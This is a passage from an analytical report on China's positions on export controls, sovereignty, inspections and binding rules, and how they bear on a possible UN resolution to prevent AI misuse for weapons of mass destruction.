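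China therefore does not object to export controls in principle, but it disputes which ones are essential and who decides. Although Wu gave no test for essential controls, he said that controls must keep up with the times and take account of developing countries' views on "control criteria and lists". His wording would allow new controls on AI, provided that more governments helped write the lists.

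Wu did not mention AI. When China raised AI and proliferation in the Council in March 2026, it did not ask for new export controls.

### Capacity-building in practice

China's work on capacity-building covers both AI and resolution 1540. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on AI, which China drafted and more than 140 states co-sponsored. It encourages richer states and international organisations to help developing countries with AI through training, shared knowledge, infrastructure and technology transfer on agreed terms. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which China can cite against chip controls. The resolution covers only non-military AI and does not require states to prevent terrorists from using AI.

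Foreign Minister Wang Yi followed this by presenting an AI capacity-building plan in New York in September 2024. The plan is mostly an offer to help countries use AI, and it covers digital infrastructure, industry, education, data and safety. China promised to hold ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025 and proposed cooperation on assessing AI risks. Such cooperation could in principle include testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but the plan does not mention WMD.

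The courses on resolution 1540 are older and more directly relevant. China and the 1540 Committee held them in Qingdao in 2015, Xi'an in 2017, Xiamen in 2019 and Beijing in 2024, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024). They are for the officials whom governments in Asia and the Pacific appoint as points of contact with the Committee. Wu told the Committee that the 2024 course brought together participants from 27 countries and 17 international organisations and agencies to share experience of carrying out the resolution. The ministry adds that China is willing to assist other countries within its means.

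Nothing in these public descriptions indicates that either track teaches officials to prevent AI misuse. The AI programmes cover development and general safety, while the 1540 courses cover national laws, border checks and export licences. Some of the 1540 training would still be useful, because an official who understands how to control the export of a chemical reactor's design can apply much of the same law to software.

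China could combine the two fairly easily by adding a session on AI to its next 1540 course. Officials could practise drafting a criminal offence, handling a warning from an AI company and deciding when a model needs specialist testing. They could also discuss software transfers. China would not need a new UN mandate, because the Committee's work already includes helping states carry out resolution 1540. Offering such a session would be better evidence that China is serious about preventing AI misuse than another general statement.

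China also presents open-source AI as capacity-building. A university in a poor country can download a Chinese model without paying for each use, adapt it to a local language and keep its data at home. These benefits are real and do not depend on a foreign company's continued permission, but users still need computers to run the model.

### China's own export controls

China runs an extensive export control system of its own. In *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), the Foreign Ministry calls effective export control "an important means" of non-proliferation and describes the usual tools, including licences, lists of controlled items and checks on the final user. It says that China has drawn on the experience of existing control regimes. It also defends developing countries' right to dual-use technology and warns that no country should use peaceful purposes as a pretext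 for proliferation.

China's current export control system is based on the 2020 Export Control Law and a dual-use items regulation that took effect on 1 December 2024. Together they cover goods, technologies, services and related technical data. The government can also impose temporary controls on items not on its list. Exporters need a licence even for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that a customer might use it for WMD or terrorism.

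Resolution 1540 requires such laws, so they do not contradict China's position, but China's use of them is harder to reconcile with it. On 2 December 2024, the United States tightened its chip controls and the General Assembly adopted China's resolution against undue restrictions. The next day, China responded to the US controls with the kind of measure it calls coercive, banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons.

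China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic devices, are an even closer test of its objection to export controls. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs, China began to require licences to export seven of these metals and related products to any country, citing national security and its non-proliferation obligations. The resulting shortages affected carmakers in several countries, including India. China was therefore restricting a developing country's access to materials for peaceful purposes in the name of non-proliferation, as it accuses others of doing.

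In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, including on some products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. It also said it would review applications case by case if the materials were for AI research with potential military uses. A month later it suspended these rules for a year as part of a truce with the United States. The April licensing requirement is better evidence of China's normal practice, because China kept it in force during the truce.

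Beijing can say that it was defending itself, that requiring a licence is not a ban, and that it approves civilian exports. American officials say much the same about their own controls. China's position is therefore closer to an objection to controls that hurt China and that it had no part in writing than to a general principle against using export controls for political purposes.

China's membership of control regimes shows a similar pattern. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports. The group decides by consensus and chooses its own members, so it falls short of China's standard of universal participation. Since 2016 China has resisted India's admission, arguing that members should belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rule is defensible, but by applying it China helps keep a large developing country out of a group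 whose export controls affect non-members.

China remains outside the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials and equipment. Many developing countries have criticised the group as an exclusive club that restricts trade between parties to the same treaties. China's national control lists overlap heavily with the group's, so Beijing apparently agrees that many of these items should be controlled but rejects the group's authority to decide for other countries.

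### Export controls for AI

Resolution 1540 could already apply to some AI tools in a way that China would dislike, because its "related materials" include technology covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" as well as items on national lists. If the Australia Group added a type of biological design software to its lists, its members could argue that every state now had to control it. China, which is not a member, would then face a duty based on the group's list. It could reply that an arrangement is not "relevant" to states outside it. A sponsor who wanted Chinese support would do better to let each state make its own list, or to have the 1540 Committee, where China has a seat, draw up a common one.

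China could accept export controls on biological design tools more easily than on other kinds of AI. These tools are specialised and closely related to equipment and technology that China already controls, and a government can define a dangerous function, such as redesigning a toxin to escape detection, without restricting ordinary chatbots. But researchers publish many of these tools with their code, and export control systems usually exempt public information, so a licence requirement would cover only unpublished tools. It would also have to leave vaccine and drug research largely unrestricted, both because that research is valuable and to satisfy China's demand that peaceful uses be protected.

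Model weights are a harder case for export controls. China has already accepted that a government may control exports of AI technology. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app, China began requiring permission to export content recommendation and some speech technologies. It could probably add the weights of closed models under its existing laws. But publishing weights amounts to exporting them to everyone, so an effective control would require companies to obtain approval before an open release. This would hit Chinese developers especially hard and undercut China's claim that open models help poorer countries.

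The United States has hesitated to restrict open weights too. The rule it withdrew in May 2025 would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones. China has little reason to accept an international duty to restrict open weights if the country that favours the strictest chip controls would not do so itself. The two governments could more easily agree on a duty to protect closed weights from theft, which would restrict neither trade nor publication.

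A duty to control computing power would be the hardest for China to accept, because it would give the American chip controls a basis in Chapter VII. China would probably block such a paragraph unless it was so narrow that it was almost useless. Sponsors would also gain little from it, because terrorists who want advice can use a model that somebody else has trained, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Some biological design tools need relatively little computing power even for training. Chip controls may matter greatly in the competition between states, but a rule aimed at non-state actors could leave them out and lose little.

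Sponsors could instead copy a duty that China already imposes on its own exporters. A company would need permission to supply a model, a design tool or computing services if it knew, or should have known, that the customer might use them for WMD. This would not require a list of dangerous models or a general limit on chips, and honest buyers in developing countries would rarely notice it. China would find it hard to call the duty an undue restriction because its own law imposes it. The duty would not stop anyone from downloading publicly available model weights anonymously, because the developer has no customer to check.

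## Sovereignty: who enforces the rules and who may inspect

Somebody would have to enforce a duty on exporters to refuse suspicious customers. China usually approaches enforcement through sovereignty, the principle that a state governs its own territory without outside interference. It makes three claims on this basis: that each state may choose its own AI technology and regulation, that each state carries out international duties through its own laws and agencies, and that no state may police another without its consent. A text modelled on resolution 1540 would satisfy the second claim, because the resolution leaves enforcement to national laws, but outside checks would be much more contentious.

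### The choice of AI technology and rules

China set out its claim to technological choice in July 2026, in a paper for the first plenary meeting of the Global Mechanism, a new UN forum on the security of information technology. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents "digital sovereignty" as a new principle that follows "cyber sovereignty". China's State Council Information Office describes cyber sovereignty as a state's right to jurisdiction over the networks, data and online activities in its territory.

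*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) treats the right to choose suppliers as part of digital sovereignty. It says that countries may "independently choose AI technologies, products, and services" to suit their national conditions, and that nobody should force them to take sides.

China's argument that countries should be free to choose their AI partners is mostly a reply to American pressure on other countries. In August 2026 a reporter asked about a US plan to tell the signatories of an American-led AI partnership statement that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". The spokesperson Lin Jian answered that all countries could choose their own partners and asked for respect for their digital sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). China also has a commercial interest in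 free choice, which helps its companies find users abroad. The Global Times article *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) points to the US decision of 12 June to bar non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic then suspended access to them worldwide, which gave governments that had relied on those models good reason to want an alternative.

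China's version of digital sovereignty lets each state choose its own AI rules but seems to leave room for a common minimum. China voted for the legal duties in resolution 1540, and in the July paper it asks for global standards and a global system for testing the risks of large AI models.

China would be more likely to invoke the principle against a text that made one country's tests the standard for everyone. In the paper, China says that no country should unilaterally impose rules on others and that private governance should not replace governance by states. Guo Jiakun made a similar point in September 2026, when a reporter asked him about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development. According to Xinhua, he said that no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions on its own.

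### How "interdiction" left resolution 1540

The drafting of resolution 1540 is the best precedent for the other two claims. In May 2003, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, a loose coalition that had 14 members by the following spring. Its members pledged to intercept suspected weapons shipments at sea, in the air and on land. Interceptions are legally hardest at sea. A ship on the high seas is normally under the authority of only the country whose flag it flies, so a foreign navy that boards it without that country's consent usually breaks international law.

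China experienced such a search in 1993, after the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where inspectors found no such chemicals. The case helps explain why China would distrust a general call to stop ships based on one government's intelligence, though its ambassador did not mention the *Yinhe* when he spoke in the Council in 2004.

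Bush proposed what became resolution 1540 in September 2003, four months after announcing the Proliferation Security Initiative. Early drafts asked states to interdict shipments. In the talks among the five permanent members, the United States reportedly worked hardest to win over China, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN*. China doubted that intercepting ships was legal. Before submitting the draft to the full Council on 24 March 2004, the United States removed the reference to interdiction and instead urged states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". In the final resolution, this phrase appears in paragraph 10, which only "calls upon" states to act, consistently with international law.

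Wang Guangya, then China's ambassador to the UN, confirmed the change in the open debate of 22 April, saying that China had requested the deletion of a reference to interdiction (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004). He did not say exactly why, but he described the remaining text as an effort to strengthen cooperation "on the basis of existing international law", and he wanted states to resolve proliferation issues through dialogue. Presumably he thought that interdiction could go beyond existing law and would replace dialogue with force.

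Wang explained China's vote six days later, after the Council had adopted the resolution, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). He said China had voted in favour because the resolution complied with existing international law on trafficking by non-state actors. He said states should carry it out peacefully, as equals, in strict compliance with international law, and through dialogue where they disagreed. He also asked for protection of peaceful uses. He did not mention interdiction or the Proliferation Security Initiative, so the evidence linking the Initiative to China's objection comes mainly from press reports.

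The United States read the same text differently. Shortly before Wang spoke, the American representative, James Cunningham, welcomed the call for cooperative action, called the Initiative valuable "in this regard" and said he hoped all states would join it. Arms Control Today concluded in *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* that the concept of interdiction had survived in a more ambiguous phrase. China had stopped the Council from endorsing interdiction by name, and that was enough to win its vote even though it had not obtained a ban.

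China did not have to press for national enforcement, because the sponsors themselves proposed that each state enforce the rules at home, as France's representative confirmed. Other governments shared China's worry about coercion. Spain's representative said in the open debate that the draft gave no "blank check" for the use of force. After the vote, Germany's representative said that the resolution provided for no unilateral enforcement and that any such measure would need a further Council decision. Pakistan's representative said his country would refuse any inspection of its nuclear facilities. These governments had some reason to be careful, because in March an American official had told Arms Control Today that a government that did not comply might face the threat of sanctions or military force.

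China later accepted searches at sea under stricter conditions. In 2009, after a North Korean nuclear test, it voted for Security Council resolution 1874, which concerned only North Korea and called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent. A flag state that refused had to send the ship to a port for inspection. China has still not joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, which more than 100 states have endorsed. It therefore seems to object only to searches that lack both consent and a Council decision.

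### Inspections that China accepts

China's record on chemical weapons is the strongest evidence that it accepts some outside inspection. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to them. China's State Council Information Office says inspectors had visited sites in China 701 times by the end of 2024, including 508 visits to civilian industrial facilities. The office also says China has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other party.

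The size of China's chemical industry explains much of the number of inspections, because the treaty covers plants according to what they make and how much. That number shows that China complies, but not that it is unusually keen on inspections. Still, Chinese companies with trade secrets to protect have let international inspectors in hundreds of times.

Most of these were routine visits to sites that China had declared. The convention also allows challenge inspections, which let one party demand a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory. No party has asked for one, so nobody knows how China would react.

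China is less cooperative when an investigation could assign blame. In 2018 a majority of the parties tasked the OPCW with identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, against China's wishes. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) told a UN committee that states should avoid attribution efforts that went beyond the convention's mandate, because he worried that they would divide the parties further.

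China's position on nuclear verification depends on what would be inspected. It hosts monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty and supports an "internationally verifiable" ban on producing fissile material for weapons. On China's own arsenal, however, the State Council Information Office says transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security.

China has accepted inspectors where a treaty defines what they may look at and binds the other parties equally, but it resists them where they might expose its nuclear forces or accuse a government. Checks on AI companies should be easier for Beijing to accept because they would be more like inspections of chemical plants than of missile bases. But Chinese leaders may come to see their best models as strategic assets, and the checks would then no longer be easier to accept.

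### A verification protocol for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In the 1990s its parties began to negotiate a protocol to add verification, meaning outside checks that a state keeps its commitments. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. According to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) by CBW Events, a British research service that reports on these meetings, the talks stopped because they worked by consensus, although several delegations wanted to continue without the United States.

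China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China took an active part in those negotiations and regretted their failure. China still wants a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Sun Xiaobo called for one again at the UN in October 2025, in his *Statement at the General Debate*.

China risks little by supporting such a protocol while Washington opposes it, and it can take credit for welcoming inspections that it does not expect to receive. The US State Department's annual compliance report alleged that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military uses in 2024, partly with the help of AI (The Washington Times, 2025). The allegation comes from a rival government and does not prove a violation. If it is accurate, though, Beijing would have a reason to want weak inspections or none.

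The chemical inspections are the best reply, because they show that China can tolerate foreign inspectors in dual-use industries. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, suggests that Beijing may be more cooperative on biological than on nuclear weapons and that its attitude is "worth testing". China would also find it embarrassing to refuse a protocol after asking for one for so long, though it could avoid an open refusal by negotiating for narrow inspection rights. China's call for a protocol is therefore good evidence that it accepts verification in principle, but gives little indication of how much access it would allow.

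On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". According to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant", but there had been no further action on it by early December. The arms control website The Trench wrote that the speech seemed to end more than two decades of American opposition to verification, though under a less enthusiastic headline, *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

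China does not appear to have responded to the proposal directly. When a reporter asked Guo Jiakun the next day what he thought of Trump's speech in general, Guo talked about Ukraine and the importance of the UN and did not mention biological weapons, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 24, 2025*. Sun did not refer to the American idea in October either. Shen came closest to responding later that month, when he called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and said that China "welcomes concrete proposals from all sides". His statement neither endorsed nor ruled out an American plan, and Trump had not yet offered a concrete one.

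An AI system could help check compliance without sending anyone into a laboratory. It could compare the reports that states already submit with scientific papers and commercial data in many languages, as Georgetown Security Studies Review explains. This might appeal to governments that dislike inspections, but it might also worry China, because the analysis needs nobody's consent and the United States would probably build the system. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) warns that a shared system trained on classified information might leak it, and that governments might not trust the system's conclusions if they could not see how it reached them.

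The formal talks continue in a working group that the parties set up in 2022, which also decides by consensus. Its December 2025 session ended with only about half of the draft report agreed. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure makes the talks look closer to success than they are, because the remaining text includes some of the hardest questions and everything agreed so far lapses if the report as a whole fails.

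The United States has not clearly changed its position. On the first day of the August session it raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and three days later delegates were still discussing whether any future arrangements could be binding. CBW Events names Iran and Russia, but not China, as having objected in recent sessions to the direction of the draft. The Chinese intervention it describes was about a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, which the United States wanted to remove from the text. Much of the negotiation took place in private, so China may have said more about verification there.

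The group's tenth session, the last under its mandate, runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the results in 2027. Even if the group succeeds, the draft would refer verification to another working group for further discussion. China is unlikely to face a decision on biological inspections for several years.

### What the equivalents would be for AI

The closest equivalent of interdiction would be a clause allowing one state to act against a model hosted in another, for example by disabling the servers that distribute it. China has not commented on this idea, but in its July 2026 paper it calls for non-interference in cyberspace and opposes cyber sabotage of other countries' critical infrastructure. It would almost certainly demand the removal of such a clause, as it did in 2004. Sponsors could again ask for "cooperative action", this time to stop the spread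 of models that help people make WMD, but they would risk the same disagreement over what the phrase allows.

**Outside testing of models** is the only kind of check on which China has stated at least a partial view. The global testing system it proposed in July could be anything from a shared set of questions to an international laboratory. China has not said who would run the tests, who would see the results or whether a bad result would stop a company from releasing a model. It is also unclear whether the tests would cover weapons. Tao and Sun describe the proposal as a system for "cybersecurity risk levels", which would leave out knowledge of pathogens and nerve agents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers more broadly to the risk levels of large models, although the paper as a whole is about cyberspace.

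China could most easily accept common tests if each government's own agency ran them. It would find tests by an international team harder to accept, and tests by a private American organisation harder still, because it objects to private governance. Companies would also fear that tests could expose their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules on how inspectors must protect confidential information, which sponsors could adapt for AI.

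China has no known public position on giving foreign inspectors **access to data centres**, but its general claims suggest that it would refuse. It asserts jurisdiction over all digital infrastructure and data on its territory, and in its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security it asked states not to obtain data stored in another country without that country's permission.

The chemical precedent is also weaker here. An inspector at a chemical plant can compare equipment and stocks with what the company has declared. In a data centre, the same chips can run banking software or a biological design tool, and finding out which may require inspecting customers' data. Remote checks on how much computing power a centre uses would be less intrusive, but a rule aimed at non-state actors would lose little without them, as it would without chip controls.

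**Compulsory incident reports** would probably be easier for China to accept, but it has not said officially whether it would agree to an international reporting duty. The July paper does not mention such reports. Neither China nor the United States has published reporting rules for their planned incident channel. In other fields, China already accepts duties to share information abroad. It makes regular declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has an agreement with Russia on advance notice of ballistic missile launches. Within China, the law requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities.

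International rules on AI could build on these existing practices. A company that discovered an attempt to use its model to make a weapon would tell its own government, which would warn any other country in danger and send a summary to the 1540 Committee. No foreign official would need to enter China or question a Chinese company. Beijing might still hesitate to report that a Chinese model had helped somebody make a nerve agent, because other governments could treat the report as an admission of fault. Sponsors of the rules could reduce this problem by requiring governments to describe the misuse and their response without assigning blame.

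## What China means by legally binding: its record on other weapons and technologies

A government can agree to report AI incidents and still refuse to make reporting a legal duty. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and signing is normally a first step. A political declaration creates no legal duty, although breaking one can be embarrassing. China has asked for treaties on some weapons, preferred principles on others and stayed out of several agreements.

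China may favour binding rules that restrict rival states, terrorists or criminals but not its own forces, which would explain much of this record. If so, a binding rule on AI misuse should suit Beijing, since it would not restrict the Chinese military.

### Weapons in outer space

China and Russia submitted their draft space treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2008 and a revised version in June 2014. The parties would promise not to place weapons in outer space and not to use or threaten force against each other's space objects. A weapon counts as "placed" if it completes at least one orbit, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or is permanently located in space.

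This definition leaves out missiles that take off from the ground and hit a satellite without entering orbit. China has such missiles and used one in January 2007 to destroy an old weather satellite of its own, which left thousands of pieces of debris. The draft would forbid China to fire at another party's satellite but would let it go on building, testing and storing the missiles. The United States made this objection to both versions. It also had a military interest in rejecting them, because its planners have wanted interceptors in orbit, on and off, since the 1980s, and the treaty would have banned them.

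The other main criticism is that the draft has no verification. The 2014 version recognises that checks are needed but leaves them to a possible later protocol. China and Russia had argued in 2006 that verification in space would be technically difficult and expensive, and that states could agree on the ban first. That approach is defensible, since the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit without giving anyone a right to inspect satellites, and most governments still consider it worth having. But on biological weapons, China insists that a binding protocol must include verification. A Chinese call for a "legally binding" instrument therefore does not necessarily mean that China also wants outside checks.

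China asks for binding law on weapons in space, but it has rejected a voluntary limit on its own programme. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on states to pledge not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, a pledge the United States had already made. The vote was 155 to 9, with China and Russia against. China objected that a pledge about one kind of test would do little for arms control. It had a point, since the pledge did not limit the missiles themselves.

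Negotiations on the draft treaty have never begun, because the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and the United States opposes the text. China can therefore keep asking for the treaty without having to decide how much inspection of its own satellites it would accept.

### Autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can find, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols.

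China has supported binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons longer than most major military powers. In 2016 it suggested a protocol similar to the one that bans blinding lasers. In April 2018 it told the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that it wanted a short protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It then made clear that the ban would not cover developing them.

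China's definition of the weapons it would ban is very narrow. A paper that it submitted that month gave five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of conditions and targets.
- It can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

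Few armies would want a weapon that meets China's definition. A drone that hunts tanks on its own would fall outside it if the drone had an off switch or could tell soldiers from civilians. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that kill regardless of target, so a ban would add little on this point. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable group kept essentially the same five characteristics, while the acceptable group could be highly autonomous as long as people could suspend them.

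A more generous reading is that states may find it easier to agree on the worst weapons first and regulate the others later. Many governments now favour a combination of bans and lesser restrictions, but most of them want the ban to cover weapons that could realistically be built.

The dispute over the definition has continued. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the expert group's description. Most states wanted to delete it, because a weapon's lethality depends on how it is used, and the word could exempt weapons that only injure people or damage objects. China and the others replied that "lethal" appears in the group's mandate. In September 2025, 42 parties to the convention, not including China, declared themselves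 ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the group's draft.

China's official position a month later helps to explain why. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but calls for consensus first on how to define the weapons and on the scope of the rules. It does not specify when conditions would be mature. Because China's own definition is far from the majority's, China can delay negotiations for years by holding to it.

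China's votes in the General Assembly have been similarly cautious. It abstained in December 2023, when the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The 2024 vote was 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. Bruun and colleagues record that China abstained again in 2025, when the Assembly adopted a third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with the United States among the opponents. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, presents the 163 votes for a resolution in October 2026 as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons, but that total does not show how China voted.

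China prefers to discuss these weapons under the convention, so it had a reason to dislike the 2024 resolution, which arranged two days of talks in New York. That reason is less convincing for the 2025 resolution, which created no new forum and mainly asked the convention's parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". China did not vote for that resolution either, although it says it wants such negotiations eventually.

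### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's parties had to decide in Geneva in November 2026 whether to start negotiating a protocol. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within one year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main parts in brackets to mark disagreement. Overnight from Friday to Saturday, supporters of a treaty gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and later dropped the reference to binding elements. Russia still objected to "negotiate". At about 3:30 a.m., that word was changed to "elaborate" and a mention of "prohibitions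 and restrictions" was removed.

The expert group now has a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

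The evidence on China's part in this is thin. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. It also puts European states in that group, but then names Britain, France and Germany among those that resisted a binding law, so "support or willingness" evidently covered a wide range of views. Løvold, who advocates a treaty, blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China.

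If the summary is right, China sided with the majority, or at least did not obstruct it. This is weak evidence against the view that China resists every rule on its own forces. China knew that Russia and the United States were resisting and that either could stop the talks alone, so being agreeable carried little risk. China's conduct under the new mandate will be better evidence, since the group must now write down what the instrument would ban.

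### The summits on responsible military AI

Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have each hosted a summit on the responsible military use of AI. Each summit produced a non-binding declaration.

China and the United States both endorsed the declaration of the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration called for responsible use in general terms. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, supported a longer "Blueprint for Action". China took part in that summit but did not endorse the Blueprint.

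The Seoul Blueprint stressed the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of WMD by states and non-state actors, "including terrorist groups". It also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. China declined this non-binding text, then raised almost the same danger in the UN Security Council eighteen months later. Its refusal does not show that it objected to the passage on terrorists, because the Blueprint covered many other aspects of military AI and governments had to take it as a whole.

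At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration. Neither China nor the United States did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's official account of the meeting gives no reason for not signing. According to that account, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, repeated China's positions on human control, broad consensus, the UN's role and avoiding an arms race. He also said that China would continue to modernise its armed forces with AI.

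Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gave his own reasons, which Geopolitechs summarises. He wrote that phrases such as "responsible use" were vague, that the declaration could entrench Western dominance, and that it lacked practical force. He added that China was catching up in military AI and needed to develop and deploy it without unreasonable restrictions.

Vagueness can hardly be the whole reason, because China endorsed the equally vague 2023 declaration. The complaint about Western dominance fits China's general position on small groups, though the organisers invited 85 countries and could fairly dispute that description. Jin's remark about catching up is the most informative, because in it he comes close to admitting what the hypothesis predicts. But he is a journalist, and a state newspaper can print an argument the foreign ministry has not adopted.

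China has been more accommodating inside the UN. It was not among the ten states that opposed or abstained on the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. The resolution arranged three days of informal exchanges open to all UN members and placed no limits on weapons.

### Human control of nuclear launch decisions

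At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had urged China and Russia to do the same.

The Lima statement is one of the few commitments about AI in which China accepts a limit on its most important weapons, but the limit is very light. The statement has no legal force and no verification, and it is hard to see how an inspector could check compliance, since the relevant procedures are among a state's closest secrets. It also covers only the final decision. AI can still help detect an incoming missile or recommend a response, and a leader with six minutes to decide may do little more than confirm the recommendation.

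China agreed to this principle with the United States two months after declining the Seoul Blueprint, which contained much the same sentence, so the principle was probably not its reason for declining the Blueprint. In Lima, China negotiated as an equal with the country whose nuclear forces worry it most, and it could agree to a single sentence without accepting the rest of a long document.

The vote totals for the General Assembly committee's 2025 text on AI in nuclear command do not show whether China was willing to support in the committee the position it had expressed to Biden.

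The principle has survived the change of American president, according to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is much broader than the Lima statement, because armies make thousands of decisions a day with some help from software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In Geneva that same week, the United States mentioned the two presidents' discussion of human control but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty, Bot Mutiny reports.

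### The Convention against Cybercrime

The nearest precedent for a binding UN rule on AI misuse is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, a criminal law treaty. It obliges states to act against people who misuse a technology, and it hardly concerns armed forces.

The Council of Europe adopted a cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, in 2001 and opened it to countries outside Europe. China did not join and called for a treaty written at the UN. In December 2019 it co-sponsored a Russian resolution to start drafting one, which the General Assembly adopted by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. China was thus willing to begin work on a binding treaty with the support of fewer than half of the UN's members, despite its usual demand for broad consensus.

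Agreement grew much wider during the talks, and the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024. China, Britain and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention enters into force after 40 ratifications. It is unconfirmed whether China has ratified it.

Much like resolution 1540, the convention relies on each state to enforce the rules through its own laws. The acts that parties must make crimes include breaking into computer systems, interfering with data, committing fraud online and distributing sexual images of children. Parties must also be able to preserve electronic evidence and keep a contact point available around the clock for urgent requests from abroad. An article on sovereignty bars states from using the convention to exercise police powers on another state's territory. The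 parties will meet to review how they carry out the convention, but it does not provide for inspections.

Human rights groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the treaty, mainly because of its rules on evidence. A state can ask another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no one used a computer to commit it. Each government writes its own criminal code, so it could set a long sentence for something a journalist or protester did and then request their data. Security researchers also feared prosecution for good-faith searches for security flaws.

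Supporters answer that the convention forbids states to interpret it as permitting the suppression of human rights, and that a state may refuse a request if it believes the aim is to punish somebody for their political opinions or religion. These safeguards help when the state receiving the request wants to apply them, but offer little protection when two repressive governments cooperate.

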